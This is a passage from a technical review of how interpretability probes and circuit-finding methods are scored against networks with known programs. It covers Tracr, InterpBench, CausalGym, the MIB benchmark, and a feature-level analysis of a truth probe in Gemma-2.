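Tracr gives each variable its own coordinates, which gives an unfair advantage to methods that look at coordinates one at a time. Lindner and colleagues suggest removing this advantage by rotating the basis. The researcher multiplies the residual stream by a random orthogonal matrix Q and adjusts every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The network still computes exactly the same function because Tracr's transformers leave out layer normalisation.

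The rotation doesn't change the accuracy of an L2-regularised linear probe. Such a probe minimises

$$\sum_i \mathrm{loss}(w \cdot h_i + b,\; y_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

If a rotation $Q$ turns every activation $h_i$ into $Qh_i$, a probe with weights $Qw$ makes the same predictions as a probe with weights $w$ made before the rotation, since $Qw \cdot Qh_i = w \cdot h_i$. It also has the same penalty, since a rotation preserves length. The best probe after the rotation is therefore the original best probe, rotated, and it errs on the same inputs.

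This invariance depends on how the researcher trains the probe. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights favours probes that use few coordinates, so rotation can change the probe's results. Rotation can also change the results of an L2 probe if the researcher first rescales each coordinate to have the same variance, as is common. Comparing scores before and after a rotation would show how much a method benefits from Tracr's tidy layout.

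#### Finding enough programs

One program with 12 pairs is too small a test to rank probing methods, but more programs are available. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes an existing collection of 86 RASP programs with matching transformers. *TracrBench* uses language models to write more programs, because writing them by hand is laborious. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) generates programs at random, choosing operations about as often as they occur in human-written ones. Random generation could supply thousands of pairs, though many of the programs may compute nothing that anyone would think to probe for.

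### Direct tests of probes on compiled models

Lindner and colleagues suggested that running a probe on a compiled model, whose representations researchers fully understand, would help in interpreting the same probe's accuracy on a real network. They did not run this test. They advised treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, since real networks are much less orderly.

A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no published study that trained ordinary classifier probes on Tracr models and scored them against the program's variables, though one may exist. Researchers have mainly used compiled models to test methods for finding circuits. *InterpBench* (2024), for example, evaluates five such methods on networks with known programs. One of them is called Subnetwork Probing, but it looks for a circuit and is not a classifier probe.

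The nearest thing to a direct test comes from Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, who transferred compiled programs into a pretrained language model. They used Tracr to compile programs for checking brackets, counting the letter x and adding two numbers. For each one, they fine-tuned GPT-2-large so that a linear map could turn its residual stream into that of the compiled network. The loss was

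$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{alg}} + L_{\text{text}}$$

The first term is the error on the task. The second measures the mismatch between the mapped activations and those of the compiled network, averaged over its layers. The third keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original.

The linear map works as a probe for all the program's variables at once. After training, Vergara-Browne and Soto used it to read intermediate variables from GPT-2's activations. Adding noise to the subspace that the map reads lowered accuracy on the task much more than adding noise to random directions. They take this as evidence that the model uses the variables.

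This is limited evidence about probes, because Vergara-Browne and Soto trained the network both to suit the map and to depend on the map's subspace. At the last layer they matched to the compiled network, they replaced everything outside the subspace with the corresponding part from another example, so the later layers had to get the answer from inside it. But a compiled program has normally finished by its last layer, where the residual stream contains the answer alongside every earlier variable. Noise in the whole subspace could therefore ruin the output even if GPT-2's later layers read only the answer. Swapping one intermediate variable at a time would show whether the model uses that variable.

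The model's behaviour on unusual inputs also suggests that it follows the programs only partly. On bracket strings three times as long as those in training, it scored 98.5%, compared with 88.6% for a model fine-tuned without the compiled program. But on strings made up entirely of x's, the counting model scored 21.9%, compared with 33.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably doesn't represent the same variables on inputs very different from its training data.

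A direct test would take little compute, since a network like `frac_prevs` has only 14 coordinates and probes for it would train in seconds. Nobody seems to have published one, perhaps partly because much of the result for linear probes can be predicted from the network's construction. An experiment would be more informative for nonlinear probes and small training sets, where the result depends on what the probe learns.

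## Scoring interpretability methods on networks with known programs

Researchers have scored several interpretability methods against known programs, but nearly all are circuit-finding methods, not probes. These methods rank a network's components, or the connections between them, by how much they seem to matter for a task. The usual score is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it.

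A correct circuit shows which parts of a network matter but not which variables they carry, so a good score for circuit discovery does not show that probes read the right variables. The experiments are still useful to anyone who wants to score probes on networks with known programs, but they must also decide what counts as the right answer and use networks realistic enough for the results to apply to others.

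### Circuit discovery on compiled networks

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested three methods on two Tracr networks. One network reverses a list and the other is `frac_prevs`. The methods were:

- ACDC, which works backwards from the output, overwrites one connection at a time, and drops the connection if the output barely changes.
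- Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask that removes as many components as possible while keeping the output close to the original.
- HISP, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of each component.

None of the methods fully recovered the circuits that Conmy and colleagues considered correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) traced the failure to how the correct circuit was defined.

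Apart from the layers that do nothing, `frac_prevs` has four parts: the input, the first MLP, the second attention layer and the output. There are six possible connections between them, and the disputed one runs from the input to the attention layer. It carries the position of each token, which the attention head needs to select the earlier tokens.

Whether this connection belongs to the circuit depends on what the experimenter replaces it with when ablating it. If they replace it with zeros, the head no longer receives the positions and attends equally to everything, including the start token. On "xacx", the output would then be 2/5 at every position instead of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. If they copy its value from a run on another string, the output stays the same, because the positions it carries are the same in every string.

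Conmy and colleagues included the connection in the correct circuit, which is right if values are replaced with zeros, but the algorithms they tested replaced values with copies from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues also used copies to define the correct circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly for both programs. This test is undemanding, at least for `frac_prevs`, because three of its six connections are in the copy-based circuit and a random ranking would put those three on top one time in 20.

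The choice of ablation also matters in language models. The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small was originally reported to keep 87% of the model's preference for the right name when the rest of the model was ablated. Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to replace activations with averages or with activations from another input. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero.

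Probe scores have the same problem. In the earlier table for `frac_prevs`, two of the probe's five hits are for position, which the network uses at two of the three points. A researcher who tests for use by swapping activations between strings, always at the same token position, would miss this use because the swap leaves the position unchanged. Both hits would then count as false alarms, and the probe's precision would fall from 5/10 to 3/10 although neither the probe nor the network has changed. Swapping activations between different token positions would reveal the use.

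The way researchers build a test can also produce a perfect score. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, look for attention heads that behave differently when the network has to do a task. They train a small sparse autoencoder on the heads' outputs and label each output with its most active feature. The predicted circuit consists of heads with many labels that occur only in "positive" examples, where the network needs the circuit. The method reached an AUROC of 1.0 on four Tracr programs: `frac_prevs`, reversing a list, sorting it, and sorting it by frequency.

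A Tracr network does only one task, so every input uses its circuit. O'Neill and Bui therefore created negative examples by editing the activations based on the known weights. Where a head's query, key or value weights were all zero, they added random noise to the corresponding vector. Where a head had any nonzero weights, they set its vectors to zero. As a result, a head in the circuit varies in the positive examples and stays constant in the negative ones, while an idle head does the opposite.

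The negative examples thus contain the answer, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the method would do on an unknown circuit. O'Neill and Bui say that good performance was to be expected. On three circuits that people had found by hand in small language models, the method's AUROC for individual heads was between 0.83 and 0.92 with fixed settings. Those circuits may contain mistakes, so a method that identified the right heads could still score below 1.

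### Why compiled networks are too easy

Tracr's networks differ from typical trained ones in that they store each variable in its own coordinates and have no layer normalisation. Lindner and colleagues list further differences: RASP's attention patterns are all-or-nothing, and the language can't express computations that make some next words slightly more likely and others slightly less, though circuits in language models often do this.

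Success on compiled networks is only a minimum bar for interpretability methods. Failure on a compiled network isn't conclusive either, because a method might rely on something that only trained networks have.

They also tried to make the networks less tidy by compressing them. A single matrix W squeezes the D coordinates of the residual stream into a smaller number d. Every layer writes to the smaller stream through W and reads from it through the transpose of W. All the other weights stay frozen, and training adjusts W to minimise

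$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big\lVert h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the compiled network's output, $h_i(x)$ is the output of its layer $i$, and hats mark the same quantities in the compressed network. The first term preserves the output, and the second is meant to preserve the computation that produces it.

The `frac_prevs` network could shrink from 14 coordinates to 6 without performing worse. In a version with 8, the coordinates for "x", `is_x` and the final fraction mostly kept separate dimensions, while those for the letters a, b and c disappeared. The position coordinates overlapped. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions that vary most, did not pick out the useful variables in this way.

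Lindner and colleagues did not train probes on the compressed network, but a linear probe would probably look more faithful there than on the original network, because it would have less unused information to find. Two of the five false alarms on `frac_prevs` came from letters that stayed in the stream after the network last used them. If a, b and c look the same in the compressed network, a probe can't identify the letter at any layer, and it can't decode the six decoys that divide the letters in other ways.

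The compressed version of the sorting network sorted lists almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled network was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. The discrepancy came from the variable for each number's place in the sorted list. The compiled network has a separate coordinate for each place, whereas the compressed one seems to store the place as a single number.

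A yes-or-no linear probe for "this number belongs in third place" would work on the compiled network but not on the compressed one, which represents third place as a point between second and fourth on a line. Both networks arguably follow the sorting program. But the compiler's description of how the variables are stored is wrong for the compressed network, even though that network was trained to match the compiled one layer by layer.

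### Training a network to follow a program

Another approach is to start with an ordinary transformer and train it to follow the program. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2022, called interchange intervention training (IIT). The researcher assigns each of the program's variables to certain components of the network. During training, they swap a variable in the program and the corresponding components in the network, and penalise any difference between the two outputs:

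$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{(x,\,x')} \mathrm{loss}\big(H_{V\leftarrow x'}(x),\; N_{V\leftarrow x'}(x)\big)$$

The notation follows the formula for IIA, with the program as the causal model H. IIT therefore trains the network to score well on the test that researchers otherwise use to check a hypothesis.

IIT never touches components that have no variable assigned to them. Suppose the program computes V = 3x and outputs V + 2, and the network has three units whose sum is its output:

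$$p = 3x, \qquad q = x, \qquad r = 2 - x$$

Only p has an assigned variable, V. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, the network normally outputs 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which is correct. Swapping p gives 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, as the program predicts. The predictions match for every pair, so the network satisfies IIT completely. But swapping q alone gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so q affects the output although it has no role in the program.

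Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), the method behind *InterpBench*, adds a penalty for this. For each pair of inputs, training goes through these steps:

1. Pick one of the program's variables, swap it in the program, and record the output.
2. Swap the components assigned to that variable in the network, and adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the program's.
3. Pick a component with no variable assigned to it, swap that, and adjust the weights to bring the output closer to the correct answer for the base input.
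4. Run the network without any swap, and adjust the weights to bring the output closer to the correct answer.

Step 3 uses the strictness loss. If U is the unassigned component and y(x) is the correct answer, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{(x,\,x')} \mathrm{loss}\big(y(x),\; N_{U\leftarrow x'}(x)\big)$$

In the example, this would push q and r to stop depending on x. They could still contribute a constant, such as the 2 in the program's output.

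The strictness loss penalises only effects on the output, so an unassigned attention head may still write information that a probe can read, as long as later layers don't use it. SIIT networks could therefore contain the kind of unused information that causes false alarms. It would be there because of training, rather than because a compiler never clears anything away.

SIIT specifies the variables less precisely than Tracr does. It assigns them to whole attention heads and MLPs, so the researcher knows which component should carry a variable but not which direction inside its output. Nor can the researcher be certain what the component carries. Suppose the first MLP in a network for `frac_prevs` passes on the letter itself, and the attention layer works out whether it is "x". Swapping the MLP's output would still have the predicted effect every time, just as swapping both words did in the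 BERT experiment on entailment. Judged against the program, a probe for the letter would then look like a false positive, although the later layers do use the letter there.

### What InterpBench found

*InterpBench* contains 86 networks trained in this way. One follows a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification. The other 85 follow Tracr programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from *TracrBench*. The main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr-based networks, which were trained until every test swap on validation data gave the right result, for both assigned and unassigned components.

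The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, compared with one or two in most Tracr networks, so that some heads can stay outside the circuit. In the 16 main networks, swapping one component outside the circuit almost never changed the output, and the component with the largest effect changed it 9% of the time. In networks trained with ordinary IIT, several components outside the circuit had large effects.

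The circuits perform less well when the experimenters replace all the components outside them at once with their average activations, which should not hurt accuracy if those components only contribute constants. Accuracy then ranged from 63% to 100% across the 14 networks with categorical outputs. The network for `frac_prevs` gave no answers within the required margin of 0.05. It gave 84% within 0.25, but that is a loose margin for a fraction between 0 and 1.

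So many changes at once may put a network in a state it never encountered in training. Training had also swapped only one unassigned component at a time, so a network could have learned to rely on several of them jointly. For the 69 networks added later, each unassigned component had a 50% chance of being included in the swap, which discourages the network from using one as a substitute for another. If a network relies on components outside its official circuit, a benchmark would wrongly count some of a probe's correct detections of those components as false alarms.

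*InterpBench* checked how realistic its networks are by comparing them with transformers trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. One check compared the weight distributions of networks for `frac_prevs`. The other pruned networks for five tasks with ACDC at a range of thresholds, and measured how closely the accuracy of the *InterpBench* networks followed that of the ordinary ones.

| Similarity to ordinary training | Tracr | SIIT | IIT |
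|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in weights (KL divergence, lower is closer) | 6.87 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of accuracy under pruning | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

By both measures, SIIT networks are much closer to ordinary ones than Tracr networks are, and IIT networks are slightly closer still. But two networks with similar weight distributions can store their variables quite differently, and probes depend on how the variables are stored. Each network also does only one task, which would give sparse autoencoders too few features for a meaningful test, so *InterpBench* left them out.

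The benchmark's main comparison covered five circuit-finding methods. Two were versions of Subnetwork Probing, one masking components and the other masking connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between two activations. The fifth method, ACDC, did best overall. The effect size below is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score for the other method.

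| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork Probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

The advantage over the second method in the table is doubtful because it is small and, with ten pairwise comparisons between five methods, one p-value of 0.028 could easily be chance. The advantage over the third is much clearer, though earlier tests on a handful of tasks had failed to show it. Some comparisons therefore need a larger set of known circuits to settle.

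EAP's poor result may be partly due to SIIT. EAP depends on gradients, which were very small in the benchmark's networks, possibly because training had continued until the scores were perfect. *InterpBench* describes itself as a worst-case analysis, in which a method that fails on these small networks won't be faithful on the largest language models. That doesn't follow if the failure comes from how the networks were trained. Tests of gradient-based edits to activations on these networks would face the same difficulty.

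### How many different tests there are

The benchmark is less varied than its number of networks suggests. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, needed many different examples to train one model to find circuits in many networks. They took 30 more programs from *TracrBench*, which supplies programs with example inputs and outputs, and trained a network with SIIT for each of the 29 that compiled within the time limit. Only 8 of these networks reproduced their program's behaviour on held-out inputs.

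So SIIT often fails, at least with a fixed recipe, and the published networks are a selection of the successes. Many of the existing networks were also redundant, and Tan and colleagues dropped 48 because their circuits matched those of 8 others. After excluding a few more, they had 41 networks, 25 for training and 16 for testing.

There are probably so many duplicates because many of the programs compute a single function of each number in a list, such as its cube, its sine or whether it is prime. Tracr turns such a function into one MLP and merges consecutive steps of this kind, so the resulting circuits are identical. These programs would also be of little use for testing probes, because they have no intermediate variables. A benchmark for probes would need programs with several steps, preferably ones in which later steps no longer use earlier results.

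Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on the known circuits and applied it to the 16 test networks, where its median AUROC was 0.946. When they removed the links that let it combine information from different connections, the median fell to 0.926. They fitted a second method to each network separately, without using its circuit, and this method reached 0.950. They call these results preliminary and limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic networks.

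The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues in 2025, also includes a network with a known circuit. Most of its other circuit tests use ordinary language models whose true circuits are unknown, so MIB scores a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. MIB has a separate track for locating causal variables, which is closer to probing.

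### Whether trained transformers contain such programs

Tests on known programs would matter more if ordinary training also produced networks that follow short programs. Huang and colleagues extracted RASP programs from trained transformers, which is fairly direct evidence that training sometimes produces such networks, at least when the network can handle inputs longer than those in its training data.

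That condition makes sense because a rule such as "count the x's so far and divide by the position" works at any length, whereas a network that has learned separate patterns for each length will probably fail on longer inputs and has no short program to recover. The binary-increment network of Lu and colleagues also supports it, since the network's bit, carry and output appeared in the layers where a program written in advance placed them.

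These were small networks trained on tasks that have a short exact solution. Even on such tasks, a network may not use the obvious program. The formula for digit extraction suggests computing a quotient, but Darade and Thorat's network didn't use the quotient at the position where probes found it. Lindner and colleagues think no one is likely ever to compile a full language model, and RASP's lack of probabilities also matters most for language models. A good score on known programs is therefore better evidence about networks that do arithmetic or sorting than about how a language model decides whether a statement is true.

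### When several explanations fit

A known program might also not be the only correct description of a network. Suppose a network adds three digits by storing them in its hidden layer as h = (a, b, c) and then summing the coordinates. One causal model of this network computes S = a + b first, and another computes T = b + c first.

Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 9). Swapping S using the DAS formula with the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds 3 to each of the first two coordinates, giving (4, 5, 3). The network then outputs 12, which matches the first causal model's prediction of 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping T using the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 adds 4.5 to each of the last two coordinates, giving (1, 6.5, 7.5). The network then outputs 15, which matches the second causal model's prediction of 1 + 14 = 15.

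Both models have an IIA of 1 on every possible pair. Linear probes for S and T are also perfect, and each can read its variable along the direction that controls it. Both probes would pass every test of faithfulness described so far, although the network doesn't compute either sum at this layer. The interventions are consistent with saying that both variables are present or that neither is, so which variable a researcher finds depends on which causal model they chose to test.

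*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms can pass the same tests on one network, and treats this as a general problem of identifiability. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, these results show that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

The latter paper tries to avoid the problem by asking whether two networks work the same way, without saying what that way is. For each of two networks, the procedure takes a variant that keeps the original's algorithm. It then checks whether the variant's activations are closer to the original's or to those of the other network, allowing for any linear transformation. If s is the number of times the variant is closer to its own original over n rounds, with one comparison for each network per round, the score is

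$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

When the variant is always closer to its original, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. When the two networks are indistinguishable, the variant is closer to its original half the time, so s/n and congruity are both 1.

To test the score, the researchers wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each program, they used the technique from *InterpBench* to train 100 networks with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks that followed the same program, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that count.

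The score also separated the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models on indirect object identification. It averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. So networks with the same behaviour can have recognisably different activations, and the variable that a probe reads faithfully in one may not exist in another. But the score doesn't help to choose between the two explanations of the network that stores three digits, because both describe the same activations.

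Anthropic researchers described a related problem in 2025, in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. It concerns replacement models, which imitate part of a network using features that are easier to interpret. In their toy case, the replacement matches the original's outputs but uses a different mechanism. A simplified version starts from a network that computes the absolute value of a whole number as

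$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If the number 3 is very common in the data, a replacement might use one feature to recognise 3 and output the stored answer, and compute the rest normally. It would give the right answer for every whole number. A researcher who studied only the replacement would conclude that the network has a variable for "x is 3", but the original has two units, neither of which singles out 3. Comparing outputs can't reveal the mistake. Changing x slightly can, because the original's output rises smoothly from 3 to 3.1 as x does, whereas a feature that responds only to 3 switches off.

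## Comparisons in language models, where the true variables are unknown

Because a pretrained language model has no known program to check a probe against, researchers compare methods by how well they control the model. Each method yields a direction or subspace that is supposed to carry some variable, and researchers swap that part of the activation between two inputs. The best method is the one whose swaps most reliably produce the predicted output.

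Control over a model's output is sometimes a poor proxy for faithfulness. Changing the activations along a direction may turn "is" into "are" because the direction encodes the subject's number, or only because it raises the score of "are". Methods trained to change the output, such as DAS, therefore have an advantage whether or not they find the right variable. A low control score is also ambiguous, because the method may have missed the variable or the model may not have one.

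### CausalGym: probes against DAS

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven methods on 29 tasks, nearly all adapted from an existing set of English grammar tests. Each task uses pairs of sentence openings that differ in one feature. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" should continue with "are". The models were from the Pythia family and had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

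Every method supplies one direction for the swap from a source sentence s into a base sentence b. For a probe, the direction is its weight vector. The score is a log odds ratio:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s \mid b, s)}{p'(y_b \mid b, s)}\right)$$

Here $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the right next words for the two sentences, p is the model's probability before the swap, and p′ is its probability after it. If "is" is 20 times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is 5 times as likely as "is" after it, the odds have changed by a factor of 100 and the score is 4.6. Arora and colleagues took the best token position in each layer and averaged over layers and tasks.

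To see how much of an effect came from the method's flexibility, they adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task. They replaced the two correct words with "dog" and "give", which have nothing to do with the grammar, and trained each method again. Selectivity is again the difference between the two scores. These are the results for the largest model:

| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
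| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means clustering | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect in every model, but most of it disappeared after the correction. In models with 160 million parameters or more, linear probes were more selective than DAS. DAS also found effects in a newly initialised model.

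The correction favors probes more than it appears to. Relabelling "is" and "are" as "dog" and "give" doesn't change which sentences are in each class, so a probe learns the same direction for both tasks. It can't adapt to the new words because it isn't trained on the model's output. DAS is, so its control score shows what it can do when there is no real mechanism to find. This ability doesn't make the direction it finds on the real task wrong.

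The probe's own score is good evidence that its direction has some influence on the output, though perhaps not enough to change the answer. An effect of 3.42 multiplies the odds by about 31, so a model that favoured "is" by 50 to 1 would still choose it after such a swap. For the models above 70 million parameters, Arora and colleagues also report the better of two probes trained with different settings.

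Linear discriminant analysis did little better than a random direction, although it is designed to separate the classes as cleanly as possible. In the earlier example with y and z, it returns (1, −1), the best direction for reading y. A swap copies only the part of the difference between two activations that lies along the chosen direction. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the best direction for reading can be nearly perpendicular to that difference, so the swap changes very little. That probably explains much of the result, though 400 training examples are also too few to estimate the covariances well in the larger models.

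In two case studies, swaps along the probe's direction mostly identified the same important words and layers as DAS. A probe's accuracy can be much less useful for finding where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, a probe was accurate at every layer, while an intervention had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to the axis of the intervention narrowed the search only to layers 0 to 15.

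### The causal-variable track of MIB

CausalGym tests whether a swap moves the output towards a particular word. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets a more demanding test, because its causal models distinguish between variables that would change the output in different ways. It has five tasks for this purpose: indirect object identification, two-digit addition, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions from the ARC dataset, and questions about the country, continent or language of a city. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model does every task.

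For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the source question, and the base question labels its fourth option "K". Replacing the base question's position with the source's should make the model answer "K", while replacing its answer with the source's should make the model give the source's letter.

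The benchmark compares DAS with methods that divide the activation into units and then learn a mask that selects which units to swap. The units are single neurons (here, the coordinates of the activation), principal components, or features from publicly available sparse autoencoders. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. The table gives IIA in per cent for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

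| Method | Position, multiple choice | Position, ARC | Carry in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| Mask over SAE features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

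DAS scored highest on nearly every variable, and SAE features were generally no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues don't find DAS's lead surprising, because only DAS uses the causal model to build its features. The masks use it only to choose among existing units. DAS also has an advantage because it is trained on the task used for scoring.

The weak result for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features is more informative, since people train SAEs in the hope that their features will match the model's variables. The result applies only to the autoencoders tested, and a better autoencoder might get a stronger one.

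Some of the highest scores in the benchmark mean little. Swapping the whole activation reached an IIA of 100% at the best layer in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 when the variable was the answer. Near the end of the network, the activation at the last token determines the answer, so copying all of it copies the answer. The averages over layers and the scores for intermediate variables are better tests.

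The addition task shows that a low score can be ambiguous. For 17 + 25, the causal model carries a 1 and gets 42. Replacing that carry with the 0 from 30 + 47 changes its answer to 32. No method made Gemma-2 behave this way more often than chance, and there were only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it nonlinearly. If they have none, a method should score low, and a high score would be a reason to distrust it.

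MIB did not include a linear probe among its baselines, so its ranking can't be used to compare probes with DAS or SAE features. CausalGym provides more direct evidence, but only for grammatical features with two values and for swaps along a single direction.

### Better scores in the 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task used the same benchmark. The only team in the causal-variable track submitted two extensions of DAS, one that adds a small neural network during training and one that adds a simple nonlinear function. On the city questions in Llama-3.1, each method raised the average IIA from 75% to 83% or 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries.

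Arad and colleagues, who organised the task, warned that nonlinear methods can find features that aren't in the model. They asked for more controls to show that a method had isolated one of the model's own concepts rather than learned the variable on its own. Sutter and colleagues proved that this problem arises in general.

The simpler method did about as well as the more flexible one, so the gains probably didn't depend on flexibility. It also did no better than DAS on the carry, averaging 53% against 54%, so it evidently couldn't create just any variable researchers looked for. But the team made no submission for the name task, so the method wasn't tested on unseen names, where Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps failed.

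### A truth probe, feature by feature

Benchmarks compare methods over many variables but provide little information about what any one probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* examined a single truth probe in detail, the Gemma-2-9B-Instruct probe discussed earlier. The model received factual statements with an instruction to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. At layer 20, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98.

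The experimenters used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. Each feature i has a direction $d_i$ and, on a given input, an activation $f_i$. They ranked the features in two ways:

$$\text{alignment}_i = |w \cdot d_i|, \qquad \text{sensitivity}_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

Here w is the probe's direction and M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The overlap of about 12% is small but well above chance, which would give fewer than one shared feature in the top 100.

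They then removed groups of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the edits hadn't simply broken it.

Removing shared features flipped 27% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 6%, but the 27% came from removing 54 shared features. Removing groups of 16 flipped only 12% or 13%. When the experimenters chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features.

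A comparison of different groups of 16 features changes the interpretation further:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The experimenters chose the first group by how strongly each feature is active and how closely it aligns with the probe, without using the model's output. It still flipped more answers than the shared features. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1%, so the probe reads something that affects the answer. Ranking features by alignment alone hides this, because a feature can align with the probe but rarely be active.

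The sensitivity ranking's top features flipped even fewer answers than the probe's best-aligned features, so the ranking is a poor list of what the model uses. The 12% overlap is therefore not an estimate of how much of the probe's signal the model uses.

The behaviour in this experiment also had little to do with truth. In one set of 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710. Removing shared features weakened the model's tendency to say "True" but did not make it honest. The edit changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and it made the answers less accurate.

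These results come from one model, one layer and one task. The autoencoder supplied the units of analysis, and its reconstructions were imperfect, averaging a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real activations. Another autoencoder might divide the same direction differently and give a different overlap.

The experimenters left out a second probe, fitted by logistic regression, because changing the strength of regularisation could replace almost all of its top 30 features, even though its training accuracy stayed at 98% or above. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this as a general problem with probes, since equally accurate probes can point in different directions.

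### When the state is decodable but the answer is wrong

Probes sometimes find the right answer in a model that gives the wrong one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe with a model's yes-or-no answers about which of two things causes the other, and argues that models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it. The probe's success alone does not show that the model computes the right answer and then loses it before the output.

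In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) examined that inference. Their models read a list of pairs, each assigning a task to an entity, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the entities. In one experiment, a fully trained Pythia-1.4B answered 61% of the questions correctly. On the questions it got wrong, a probe still identified the right task 95% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six tasks in the list.

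A small example shows why this doesn't prove that the output has lost information. Suppose the right answer Z is 0 or 1, and the final activation holds Z exactly. The model gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1, so it always chooses option 0. A probe on the activation is right every time the model is wrong, but anyone could recover Z just as well from the score for option 1.

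Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore trained one decoder on the final activation and another on the model's scores for the candidate answers. Late in training, they found that the activation decoder did no better than the score decoder on the questions the model got wrong. The test was weak because both decoders had only about 20 examples per answer and were applied to new wording. Their accuracies were 14% and 18%, about the same as guessing among the six tasks.

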